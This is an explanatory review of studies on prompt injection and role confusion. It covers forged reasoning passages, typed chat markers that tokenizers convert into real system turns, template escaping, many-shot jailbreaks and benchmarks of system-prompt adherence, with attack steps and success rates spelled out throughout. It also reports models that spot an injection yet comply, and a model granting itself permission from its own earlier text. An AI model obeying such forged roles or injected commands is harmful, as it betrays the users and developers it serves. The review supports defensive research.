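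For the agent test, Ye and colleagues asked each model to summarise a web page and warned it about malicious commands in the page. The page contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords and keys. Across 100 pages, the instruction alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In the main text, success means uploading the file, but according to the appendix, the judge also counted failed upload attempts. The rates may therefore overstate how often an attacker would have received the file.

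To test whether the attack depended on the forged passages containing persuasive arguments, the researchers replaced the arguments with absurd ones, such as a rule that permits a dangerous answer if the user is wearing a green shirt. The absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that treated the passage as an untrusted claim should have rejected the green-shirt rule.

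Style made a much larger difference. When Gemini rewrote each forged passage in ordinary prose, with instructions to keep its content, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell for all six models. Further tests changed one feature of the style at a time. Turning the clipped fragments into normal sentences lowered success from 61% to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. The paper reports these results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%, which doesn't match the 61% starting figure. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the features than for their exact percentages.

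The probe scores changed along with the success rates. On gpt-oss-20b, forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues think the forgeries exaggerate the features that the model associates with reasoning. After the rewrite, the forgeries' score fell to 29% according to the paper's text, or 20% according to its table of style features.

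These results describe models from late 2025. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a write-up last updated in June 2026, states that leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They seem to do this by learning to distrust their own reasoning when it doesn't sound right, rather than by correctly identifying its source. The write-up presents this as an impression and gives no new success rates.

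Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command in one of its answers, then treats it as a real instruction in a later turn. An agent that needs a person's permission to buy or delete something could therefore give itself that permission.

### Perceiving a role or memorising an attack

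Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can perceive the role of the text, for example by identifying a product review as tool output and ignoring any command in it. Or it can have memorised the attack, so that it refuses the command because it resembles one from its training. A new wording can defeat memorisation but should make no difference to a model that perceives the role.

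Memorisation also causes problems for honest users. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious uploads may refuse one that its owner requests. A model that has learned to rely less on text resembling reasoning must also rely less on its own reasoning, because it can't reliably tell the two apart. Ye and colleagues regard this as a safety problem in itself. If a model no longer acts consistently on its reasoning, people who read the reasoning learn less about why the model acted. Memorisation may also explain why Wallace and colleagues' trained model refused harmless requests, although nobody has tested that explanation.

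Ye and colleagues conclude from the evidence on styles and markers that current models resist injections by memorising them, which is probably too simple. The fine-tuned Qwen model of Edelman and colleagues resisted new examples of the kind of attack it had trained on, but failed on another kind. It had therefore learned a rule that extends beyond memorised attacks, but it had not learned to identify roles correctly. A high score on unfamiliar wordings is thus weak evidence that a model can identify roles, unless the test also varies the type of false cue.

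### Causes and correlations

The style-removal experiment gives good causal evidence about behaviour, because compliance fell when the researchers changed the wording but kept the request and the argument. Rewriting a passage can weaken it in other ways, for example by removing repetition and emphasis, but the success of the absurd arguments suggests that persuasive force mattered little.

It is harder to show that the wording works by changing the role the model assigns to the text. As evidence, Ye and colleagues compared the reasoning scores of all 626 forged passages, original and rewritten, with whether the attacks succeeded. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group. But half of the passages were rewritten versions, which had both low scores and low success rates. Pooling the two halves would produce a steep trend even if scores and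 success were unrelated within each half.

Their second agent experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers placed the same command to upload a secret file in 212 different frames, some of which stated plainly who had written it while others imitated chat formats. They measured the user score on the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts with gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the frame's claimed role. In their fitted equation, a command in a frame claiming the assistant role has about a 10% chance of success at a user score of 0 and about 70% at a score of 50%. However, the frames differ in other ways, and one of those differences could raise both the score and the success rate.

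Because these experiments vary the text, they make role confusion a plausible cause of the attacks' success and a good predictor of it, but they don't establish that it is the "causal driver" described in the paper. A direct test would leave the text unchanged, push the hidden states towards or away from the user role, and check whether the model's compliance changes.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared role probes with other internal signals on two newer open models. They measured how well each signal separated attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, treating successful and failed attacks separately. The table shows three of their five signals. Each value is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

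| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe, which measured the system score of the untrusted text, was better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones, as the theory predicts, though the gap was small on Gemma. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts away from the original instruction, tracked success more closely than the probe on both models. PIShield, a classifier trained to detect that an injection is present, did better on failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant attack is easy for the model both to recognise and reject. They caution that differences in wording, length or attack type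 may explain part of the pattern, and call for causal interventions.

They also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues whose result is hard to explain with a theory based only on perception. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where Qwen3-8B had received an injection and a probe had detected it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A model that notices an attack and goes along with it has not simply mistaken the attacker for the user, although recognising a risk is not quite the same as recognising who wrote a text.

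### What the probes can and cannot show

A linear probe can show that a simple classifier can read certain information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. The role probe has no category for text without a role, so it must divide 100% among the roles on its list. When it assigns 83% to reasoning in an unmarked conversation, this shows that the text resembles marked reasoning more than it resembles the other roles, but not that the model has identified the text as its own.

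Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in normal conversations. A probe that responds to both style and markers passes that check easily, because style and markers match in normal conversations. The tomato conversation also kept its turns in order, so the reasoning still came between a question and an answer. The reasoning's high score may reflect that position as well as its style.

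The method is also limited to models whose hidden states are accessible, and Ye and colleagues applied it to four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Four of the six models in their main attack test are closed, so the only evidence of role confusion in those models is their behaviour. Ye and colleagues add that a clear linear signal is less common for the reasoning role than for the user and assistant roles, and that gpt-oss-20b, the model in their most detailed experiments, has an especially clear signal for reasoning.

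Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on single messages were inconsistent, so they trained theirs on whole artificial conversations. Surprisingly, messages made of random tokens worked best. These probes separated clean conversations from successful attacks almost perfectly, including types of attack absent from their training. Their results support the idea that role confusion is real and measurable, but cast some doubt on the exact percentages from single-message probes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) raises a related concern in its title. Its test cases change only the text in one slot of the prompt, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the surrounding task.

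Edelman and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no access to hidden states. They asked models who had sent a given part of a tool message, and the models named the wrong sender only for injected text whose instructions they had also followed. This link between misattribution and compliance disappeared when an injection included instructions on how to answer the question. Gemma 4 31B then named the correct sender almost every time and still carried out the attack, so a model's answer about who sent a text does not reliably show how much authority it gives that text.

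Answers to the same question showed that models follow different cues. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely misjudged text in a misleading style but failed when ordinary text imitated message boundaries, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Edelman and colleagues present this as a correction to the view that models judge roles by style alone. Ye and colleagues had already included position and plain statements of authorship among the false cues, so the two groups disagree less than that suggests. But Ye and colleagues' summary that "style dominates" does not hold for every model.

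### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

A model that registers every role correctly would still have to apply the instruction hierarchy. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied this step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The study's 120,000 prompts each contained two incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In some prompts, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, but one had a social advantage, such as the support of most professionals.

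For each prompt, Zeng calculated how much the tokens of each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word in the model's answer. He counted a conflict as detected when one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it. He detected 25.61% of the conflicts between system and user, and 16.42% of those between a majority and a minority. But the system's instruction prevailed in only 10.92% of the detected conflicts, while the majority's prevailed in 71.74%. The paper labels the last two figures as shares of all prompts, but the second can't be, because Zeng detected conflicts in only 16.42% of the majority-minority prompts.

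The word "detected" overstates what this measure shows, because two instructions can push a word's score in opposite directions even if nothing in the model represents which one ranks higher. Separate probes could predict the model's eventual choice from its hidden states by about the tenth layer. They also found that conflicts between system and user instructions had a different internal pattern from social conflicts. That difference may partly reflect the layout of the prompts, since only the system–user prompts placed the instructions in separate blocks.

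Zeng also changed the model's hidden states, which gives more direct evidence than a correlation. He added the average difference between the hidden states for social prompts and those for system–user prompts, hoping to make the model follow the system prompt as reliably as it followed a majority. In one example, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. The altered model used it 20 times. When he swapped the instructions, so that the system prompt required fewer than two, the model used the word 339 times and wrote nonsense. The change had strengthened the instruction to use the word at least ten times, regardless of who gave it. He examined only a few such cases, and random changes of the same size sometimes had similar effects.

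Ye and colleagues tested their role scores on 160 conflicts from the benchmark that Zeng had expanded. The ratio of system score to user score, measured before gpt-oss-20b wrote anything, predicted with an accuracy of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user, where 0.5 is guessing. The number of tokens in the prompt predicted this with an accuracy of only 0.59. Because the role scores don't fully predict the outcome, the model may sometimes register both roles correctly and still follow the user.

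## How can user text pass as a more trusted source?

A customer of the shop cannot write in the system block, but can type a fake marker for the end of the user block, a fake start of a system block, and then a sentence that lifts the 10% cap. A longer forgery might include invented earlier turns in which the assistant has already granted discounts above the cap. These attacks don't challenge the instruction hierarchy, because a model that ranks its sources perfectly can still obey a forgery if it mistakes the customer's text for the developer's.

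### Which typed markers become real

The tokenizer gives each token a numeric identifier, and the model looks up the learned vector, a list of numbers, for that identifier. Special tokens have reserved identifiers, which typed text should never produce. In Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, a typed copy of the opening marker should reach the model as six ordinary tokens instead of one reserved token. Only the server's software determines which of these the model receives, and the application's logs look the same either way.

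Much of the software for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, does not make this distinction by default. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that, with default settings, every one turned a marker typed in a user message into the reserved identifier. If the shop ran one of these models with those settings, a customer could open a real system block from the chat window.

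The usual advice is to turn on an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. Even with this option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers remained open to forgery, because the option applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as special. The option worked for all 16 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but left 84.7% of the Qwen models exposed. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same flaw in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Those 33 cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

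### How much a real marker adds

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much of a forgery's success comes from the reserved identifiers and how much from the look of the text. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. Each forgery closed the tool block, opened a system block containing the instruction, and opened a user block. The attack succeeded if the agent's next step called the tool the attacker named.

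The researchers prepared two versions of each forgery with exactly the same characters. One kept the reserved identifiers, and the other spelled the markers out in ordinary tokens. Spelling them out adds 7 to 33 tokens, which might affect the model on its own, so the researchers lengthened the first version by the same amount, breaking up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. The value of the reserved identifiers is then the difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

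Δ = ASR(reserved markers, matched length) − ASR(same characters in ordinary tokens).

Each row of the table covers 400 cases, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last column shows a version that replaced the markers with role labels in plain words.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved markers | Ordinary tokens | Gap, in points | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
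| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 | 57.8% |

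Three of the four models relied heavily on the reserved identifiers. On Llama and Seed-OSS, markers forged in ordinary tokens, without the reserved identifiers, did worse than plain labels and so gave the attacker no advantage.

Qwen3-8B responded mainly to the text. Capitalising the first letter of each imitated marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on the others. When the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning, the gap between reserved and imitated markers for harmful actions grew from 8 points to 50, because the imitation's success rate fell to 35.8%. Qwen apparently needed reasoning to infer from the text that a new turn had begun, while the reserved marker worked without it.

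In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, Deng and colleagues found no effect from splitting the markers. Zhan and colleagues reproduced the result and attributed it to the measure, a probability that was already above 99% in every case and so could barely fall.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to how models learn. During chat training, reserved markers appear only at genuine boundaries, so their vectors can become a signal that a new turn with new instructions has started. As evidence, they compared three chat models with their versions from before instruction training and found that the chat model in each pair gave more weight to the reserved markers.

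The signal lies in a marker's vector rather than its characters, which weakens the obvious defence of splitting any marker a user types. On Llama, the researchers replaced each marker's vector with that of the most similar ordinary token, and the attack succeeded as often as before. They then tested more than a hundred alternative spellings per model against a server that splits every typed marker. Depending on the model, the best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the success rate without the defence. Splitting markers therefore stops the simplest forgery but gives little protection against an adaptive attack.

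### When a look-alike is enough

Yang and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They placed forgeries in the user's message while five open models did routine tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. An attack succeeded if the model printed a string the attacker had chosen. A bare instruction succeeded in 62.5% of cases, one after a misspelled imitation of a boundary in 93.0%, and one after a real boundary in 99.9%. When the researchers removed the reserved identifiers but kept the characters, success fell only to 92.8%, so in this test the shape of a boundary added about 30 percentage points and the identifier about 7.

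Without a warning, the models in this test already followed most of the bare instructions, which left little for the identifier to add. The researchers then added one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data. With this warning, the bare instruction succeeded in only 4.1% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, but a forged turn with real markers still succeeded in 98.3%. Without the identifiers, the forged turn's success rate fell to 50.0%. That drop of 48 points is close to what Zhan and colleagues measured on the same model. The warning's effect varied widely across models, stopping nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on gpt-oss-20b.

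Yang and colleagues propose encoding users' text with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot convert typed characters into reserved identifiers. This guarantees that no message can contain a real marker, and it leaves the message's text unchanged. However, the average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0% after the change, apparently because the attacker's instruction now sat inside the user's own turn instead of a separate block.

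Deleting the markers from users' messages reduced forged user turns further, to 74.6%, but also damaged legitimate text. The researchers tested this with 200 questions that required a model to copy, count or edit its own markers, as a programmer working on a chat template might ask. Accuracy was 2.2% with deletion, 8.5% with no defence and 59.9% with the modified tokenizer.

Leading closed models are also vulnerable to imitations made entirely of ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues combined imitated boundaries with text in the style of a user and placed both in tool results. On their own set of simple office and household tasks, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, carried out the forged user's task in 98.5% to 100% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, at 72.5%. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so a model could not reject them for looking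 malicious and had to identify who was asking.

They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete agent tasks, where some of the attacker's requests are plainly harmful. A model may refuse those even from its real user, so the researchers divided the forgery's success rate by the rate at which the model obeyed a real user who asked for the same thing. The ratio ranged from 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 103.6% for Claude Opus 5. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from 100%, meaning that a forged user request had about as much influence on Opus 5 as a real one.

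These tests let the attacker insert text without reformatting. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to a format that alters some characters. With that format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and adapted the attack, the ratio for Opus 5 was 83.6%.

### Checking the model's reading against the truth

Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen against one kind of false cue. Its accuracy in naming the sender rose from 0% to 100% on that kind, but the training left it vulnerable to the other. They therefore doubt that more training on forgeries would be enough.

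Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and uses the sender information that the server always has for each message. Their role probes estimate whether each token in a message belongs to a tool result. The detector raises an alarm if the score of the most suspicious token passes a threshold. Using the highest score instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding a forgery in a long stretch of harmless text.

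The probes caught more than 99% of the successful forgeries on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with no false alarms on the clean test conversations. They also caught every forgery that told the model to lie about the text's source. The simpler method of asking the model where the text came from had failed when forgeries included that instruction.

The experiment measures detection, so it doesn't show how installing the detector would change the attack success rate. That change would depend on whether the application deletes the flagged text, stops the task or asks the user. The detector also cannot recognise an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. Its probes only separate tool results from other text, so the tests don't show whether it would catch the shop's customer, who forges a system message inside a user message.

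### When the application merges the roles

A developer can also remove the boundary by accident. Suppose the shop's developer writes one text with the instructions, the discount cap and a slot for the customer's message, and the application sends the completed text to the model as a single user message. The chat template then marks all of it as the user's, and any role labels the developer wrote inside it are ordinary characters. The cap has the same official authority as the customer's words, so even a model that read every real marker correctly would have no basis for ranking one above the other.

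Rashidi (2026) tested applications of this type in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*. Handlebars is a program for filling slots in a text, originally for web pages. By default it escapes whatever goes into a slot, rewriting characters that have a special function in HTML, the language of web pages. Developers can also insert the text raw. Escaping protects web pages from malicious code, and a developer might assume that it protects a prompt too.

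Angle brackets have a special function in HTML, but square brackets, colons and hash signs don't, so HTML escaping breaks some imitated role markers and leaves others intact. Rashidi counted how many markers of each format survived escaping, then measured how often a forged marker made the model abandon its task and print the attacker's chosen word. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Format of the forged markers | Markers that survive escaping | Success, raw | Success, escaped |
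|---|---|---|---|
| No markers, only an instruction | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" with a colon | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped only where it damaged the markers. The individual percentages are rough because there were only 16 scenarios, each run three times, but the two formats whose markers escaping left intact showed no change. The three fully exposed formats, out of seven, in the paper's conclusion seem to include the version without markers.

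That version is the more serious problem for the developer. A bare instruction succeeded 88% of the time, more often than three of the marked forgeries. Escaping therefore could not have made the application safe, even if it had broken every marker. Across all formats, escaping lowered the success rate from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. No attempt succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without escaping. When the attacker instead asked for a secret in the developer's instructions, comparable to the supplier note, the three OpenAI models revealed it in 13% to 35% of trials without escaping. Escaping made no statistically significant difference.

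Rashidi used hosted models, which received the forged markers as ordinary text. He expects raw insertion to be riskier on a local server that converts typed markers into real ones. He recommends leaving escaping on and adding a real separation between instructions and data. For the shop, this would mean sending the developer's instructions in the actual system role, which gives the model a boundary that escaping alone cannot supply.

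### Invented conversations

An attacker can also forge earlier assistant turns, because the model cannot check whether it wrote them. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) and *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) both describe jailbreaks that manipulate the conversation history.

The best-known attack with invented turns is many-shot jailbreaking, which became practical when providers offered models that accept very long inputs. The user writes many made-up dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes tests with up to 256 such dialogues. The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among other models.

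It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. After a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without any instruction. After enough dialogues in which the assistant complies, it tends to comply again. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of dialogues. In its simplest form, with n dialogues and p the probability of a particular harmful answer,

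−log p = C · n^(−α).

The model starts out more resistant when C is larger, and its resistance falls faster with each added dialogue when α is larger. A defence that raises only C can only delay the attack, because the attacker can add more dialogues. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning had this limitation.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B. Their first defence removed the model's standard role markers from the user's text, so the attacker had to label the dialogues another way. This alone eliminated harmful answers in three of four test sets when the input held as many dialogues as would fit, usually 48. Their second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, some of which showed the model refusing after a series of invented dialogues. It nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in all four sets and greatly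 reduced α, often to zero. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. The researchers tested only this one small model, with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and estimated that about 256 dialogues might still break it on one test set.

The first defence shows that real markers strengthen the attack, so some of its effectiveness probably comes from role confusion. But the attack may also work when the model doesn't mistake the invented answers for its own. People openly give models examples to imitate, and a model can follow a pattern that it correctly attributes to the user.

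*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that success depended mostly on the length of the input rather than the number of dialogues. Adding dialogues also lengthens the input, so the researchers varied the two separately. Success rose sharply near 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since Ackerman and Panickssery obtained jailbreaks with inputs a sixteenth as long.

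These studies all predate the models of 2026. The AgentDojo forgeries of Edelman and colleagues give more recent evidence about invented turns, though they were used for prompt injection rather than to elicit refused content. Each forgery contained a made-up assistant reply, user request, and tool call with its result. This short exchange was enough for the injection to work on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, without hundreds of examples.

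## How often does a plain user request beat the system prompt?

A customer can also attack the shop's assistant without forging anything. The customer might ask for 25% off, claim that the manager has already approved the discount, or ask the assistant to repeat its instructions. Each of these messages is correctly marked as user text.

Such requests have worked on real businesses' chatbots. In 2023 someone told a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot to agree with anything the customer said, and the bot then accepted a one-dollar offer for a new Tahoe. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists the case among several incidents and notes that the vendor took the bot down.

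### How a conflict test works

Researchers measure this with conflict tests. They give the model two incompatible instructions, one in the system prompt and one from the user, and count how often it follows the system prompt. They first check that the model can follow each instruction alone. Otherwise, they could mistake an inability to count words, for example, for a failure to prioritize the system prompt.

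The table shows how a conflict test of the shop's discount cap might turn out. All the numbers are invented.

| What the model receives | Result in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| The cap, and a customer who asks for a discount without naming a figure | 96 answers stay within the cap |
| No cap, and a customer who asks for 25% off | 94 answers grant 25% |
| The cap in the system prompt, and a customer who asks for 25% off | 70 stay within the cap, 20 grant 25%, 10 offer something in between |
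| The cap and the request for 25%, both in the customer's message | 60 stay within the cap, 30 grant 25%, 10 offer something in between |
| The cap in the system prompt, and a customer who asks for the returns policy in French | 97 answers are in French |

The system prompt wins 70% of the conflicts. The ten answers that offer, say, 15% obey neither side, and researchers often exclude them by calculating a priority adherence ratio,

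PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ is the share of answers that satisfy only the higher-ranked instruction and R₂ the share that satisfy only the lower-ranked one. Here the ratio is 70 / (70 + 20), or 78%.

When both instructions came from the customer, the model still kept to the cap 60 times, so it seems more likely to give small discounts whoever asks for them. Moving the cap to the system prompt added only ten, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't explain all 70 of those answers. The question about returns detects another kind of false success, since a model that refused every request would never break the cap but would be useless to the shop.

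### Results for models from 2024

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *Control Illusion*. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and combined each in turn with six pairs of incompatible requirements. One pair was a minimum of ten sentences and a maximum of four, and another was English and French. They tried each pair both ways, with one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task. This gave 1,200 test cases, and a program could check every answer.

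The table shows how often the answer met only the system prompt's requirement. In the "stressed" version, the system prompt added that the model must always follow the requirement. The last column averages six conditions, half of which used longer, more natural prompts.

| Model | One requirement alone | Conflict | Conflict, rule stressed | Average of all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
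| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

Because every requirement appeared equally often on each side, a model that ignored roles would have a PAR of about 50%. GPT-4o mini's was 47.5%, so overall the system role gave an instruction no advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 23.6%. Qwen's was 14.4%, which means that when it obeyed exactly one side, it obeyed the user about six times out of seven.

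One possible explanation is that the user's message also contained the task, which might make everything in it seem more relevant. When Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system prompt, the system's requirement succeeded less often on five of the six models with the short prompts, and only GPT-4o mini improved.

The models also had preferences of their own. To measure them, the researchers put both requirements in the user's message and calculated a bias score,

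CB = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2),

from how often the model followed each requirement. A score of 0.5 means that it followed one three times as often as the other, and many scores were higher than that. All six models preferred lower case to capitals and longer answers (in sentences) to shorter ones. A developer whose rule happens to match such a preference could easily overestimate how well the model obeys the system prompt.

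The models' answers rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share that did, at 20.3%, and even those answers followed the user more often than the system prompt. GPT-4o's share was 12.0%. Those answers almost never followed the user alone, but about half met neither requirement. Geng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's pattern to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

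*How Language Models Choose Sides* describes a newer test of eight models on 41 pairs of requirements, which includes the same-message comparison from the shop example. Some models gave the system prompt extra weight, others were little affected by it, and a third group followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B was the extreme case. It followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, almost the same as its average in *Control Illusion*.

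### Authority claimed in words

A plain-language statement of authority might carry more weight than a role marker. Geng and colleagues tested this on three of their models in the 2026 version of their paper. They put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to sources of different status: a CEO and an intern, an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the PAR for the higher-status side.

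| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue scored higher than the system role, and Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to social hierarchies, which appear throughout pretraining data, than to roles added later. The comparison exaggerates the effect. The researchers varied the order of the requirements and which one had the higher status, so a model that ignored status would again score about 50%. Qwen barely favoured the CEO over the intern, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Qwen's score rose by 40 points mainly because the competing instruction no longer had the advantage of coming from the user.

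The evidence is better for consensus, which exceeded 50% on all three models, and for GPT-4o mini, which responded to every cue. In Zeng's larger experiment on a Llama model, majorities also prevailed far more often than system prompts did.

The social cues competed only with each other, so these results don't show what happens when a customer tells the shop's assistant that the manager has approved 25% off. That claim would have to override an instruction in the system prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reuses the three cues and also keeps them within a single user message. Under the instruction hierarchy, the assistant should give the customer's claim no more weight than anything else the customer types, unless the developer has given the assistant a way to verify it.

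### Do newer models do better?

McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, published in July 2026, contains 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request. The system prompt might forbid a certain word, topic or tool, which the user then asks for. Some requests are direct, while others only lead towards the violation, as when the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. Programs checked the answers where they could, and a language model judged the rest.

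The table shows how often twelve of the 32 model configurations followed the system prompt, with separate columns for three of the six kinds of rule.

| Model | All rules | Wording and format | Confidentiality | Bans on tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 81.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 94.2% |
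| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 96.3% | 78.7% | 86.4% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 82.3% | 91.3% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 66.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 85.4% | 81.5% | 35.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 77.6% | 70.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 71.0% |

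These scores are far higher than those in *Control Illusion*, even for rules about wording and format, which both tests include. The rules and prompts differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But Llama-3.1-8B did equally badly on two different sets of requirements, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from better models and not just from easier questions.

The remaining failures vary by the kind of rule. Models kept to limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, so the shop's assistant would probably decline to discuss politics. They did worst when the system prompt banned every tool, obeying in 53.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% when it banned a single one. When users asked them to leave out details that the system prompt required them to report, they often did so. Grok 4.20, which ranks fourth overall, broke almost a third of the confidentiality rules, the kind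 of rule the shop's supplier note depends on.

Compliance depends heavily on how the developer words the system prompt. On a matched set of direct requests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. It fell to 85.0% with a still stricter version that dictated the refusal the model should give. An answer could then keep the rule but fail for not using the prescribed refusal, so the drop doesn't mean that users got the model to break the rule more often.

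When the contradiction came from a tool instead of the user, Grok 4.20 fell from 92.7% to 61.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 100%. Across all 32 configurations, models were better at refusing to disclose information (80.3%) than at ignoring a tool's instructions about the language or format of the answer (49.8%).

### More than two ranks

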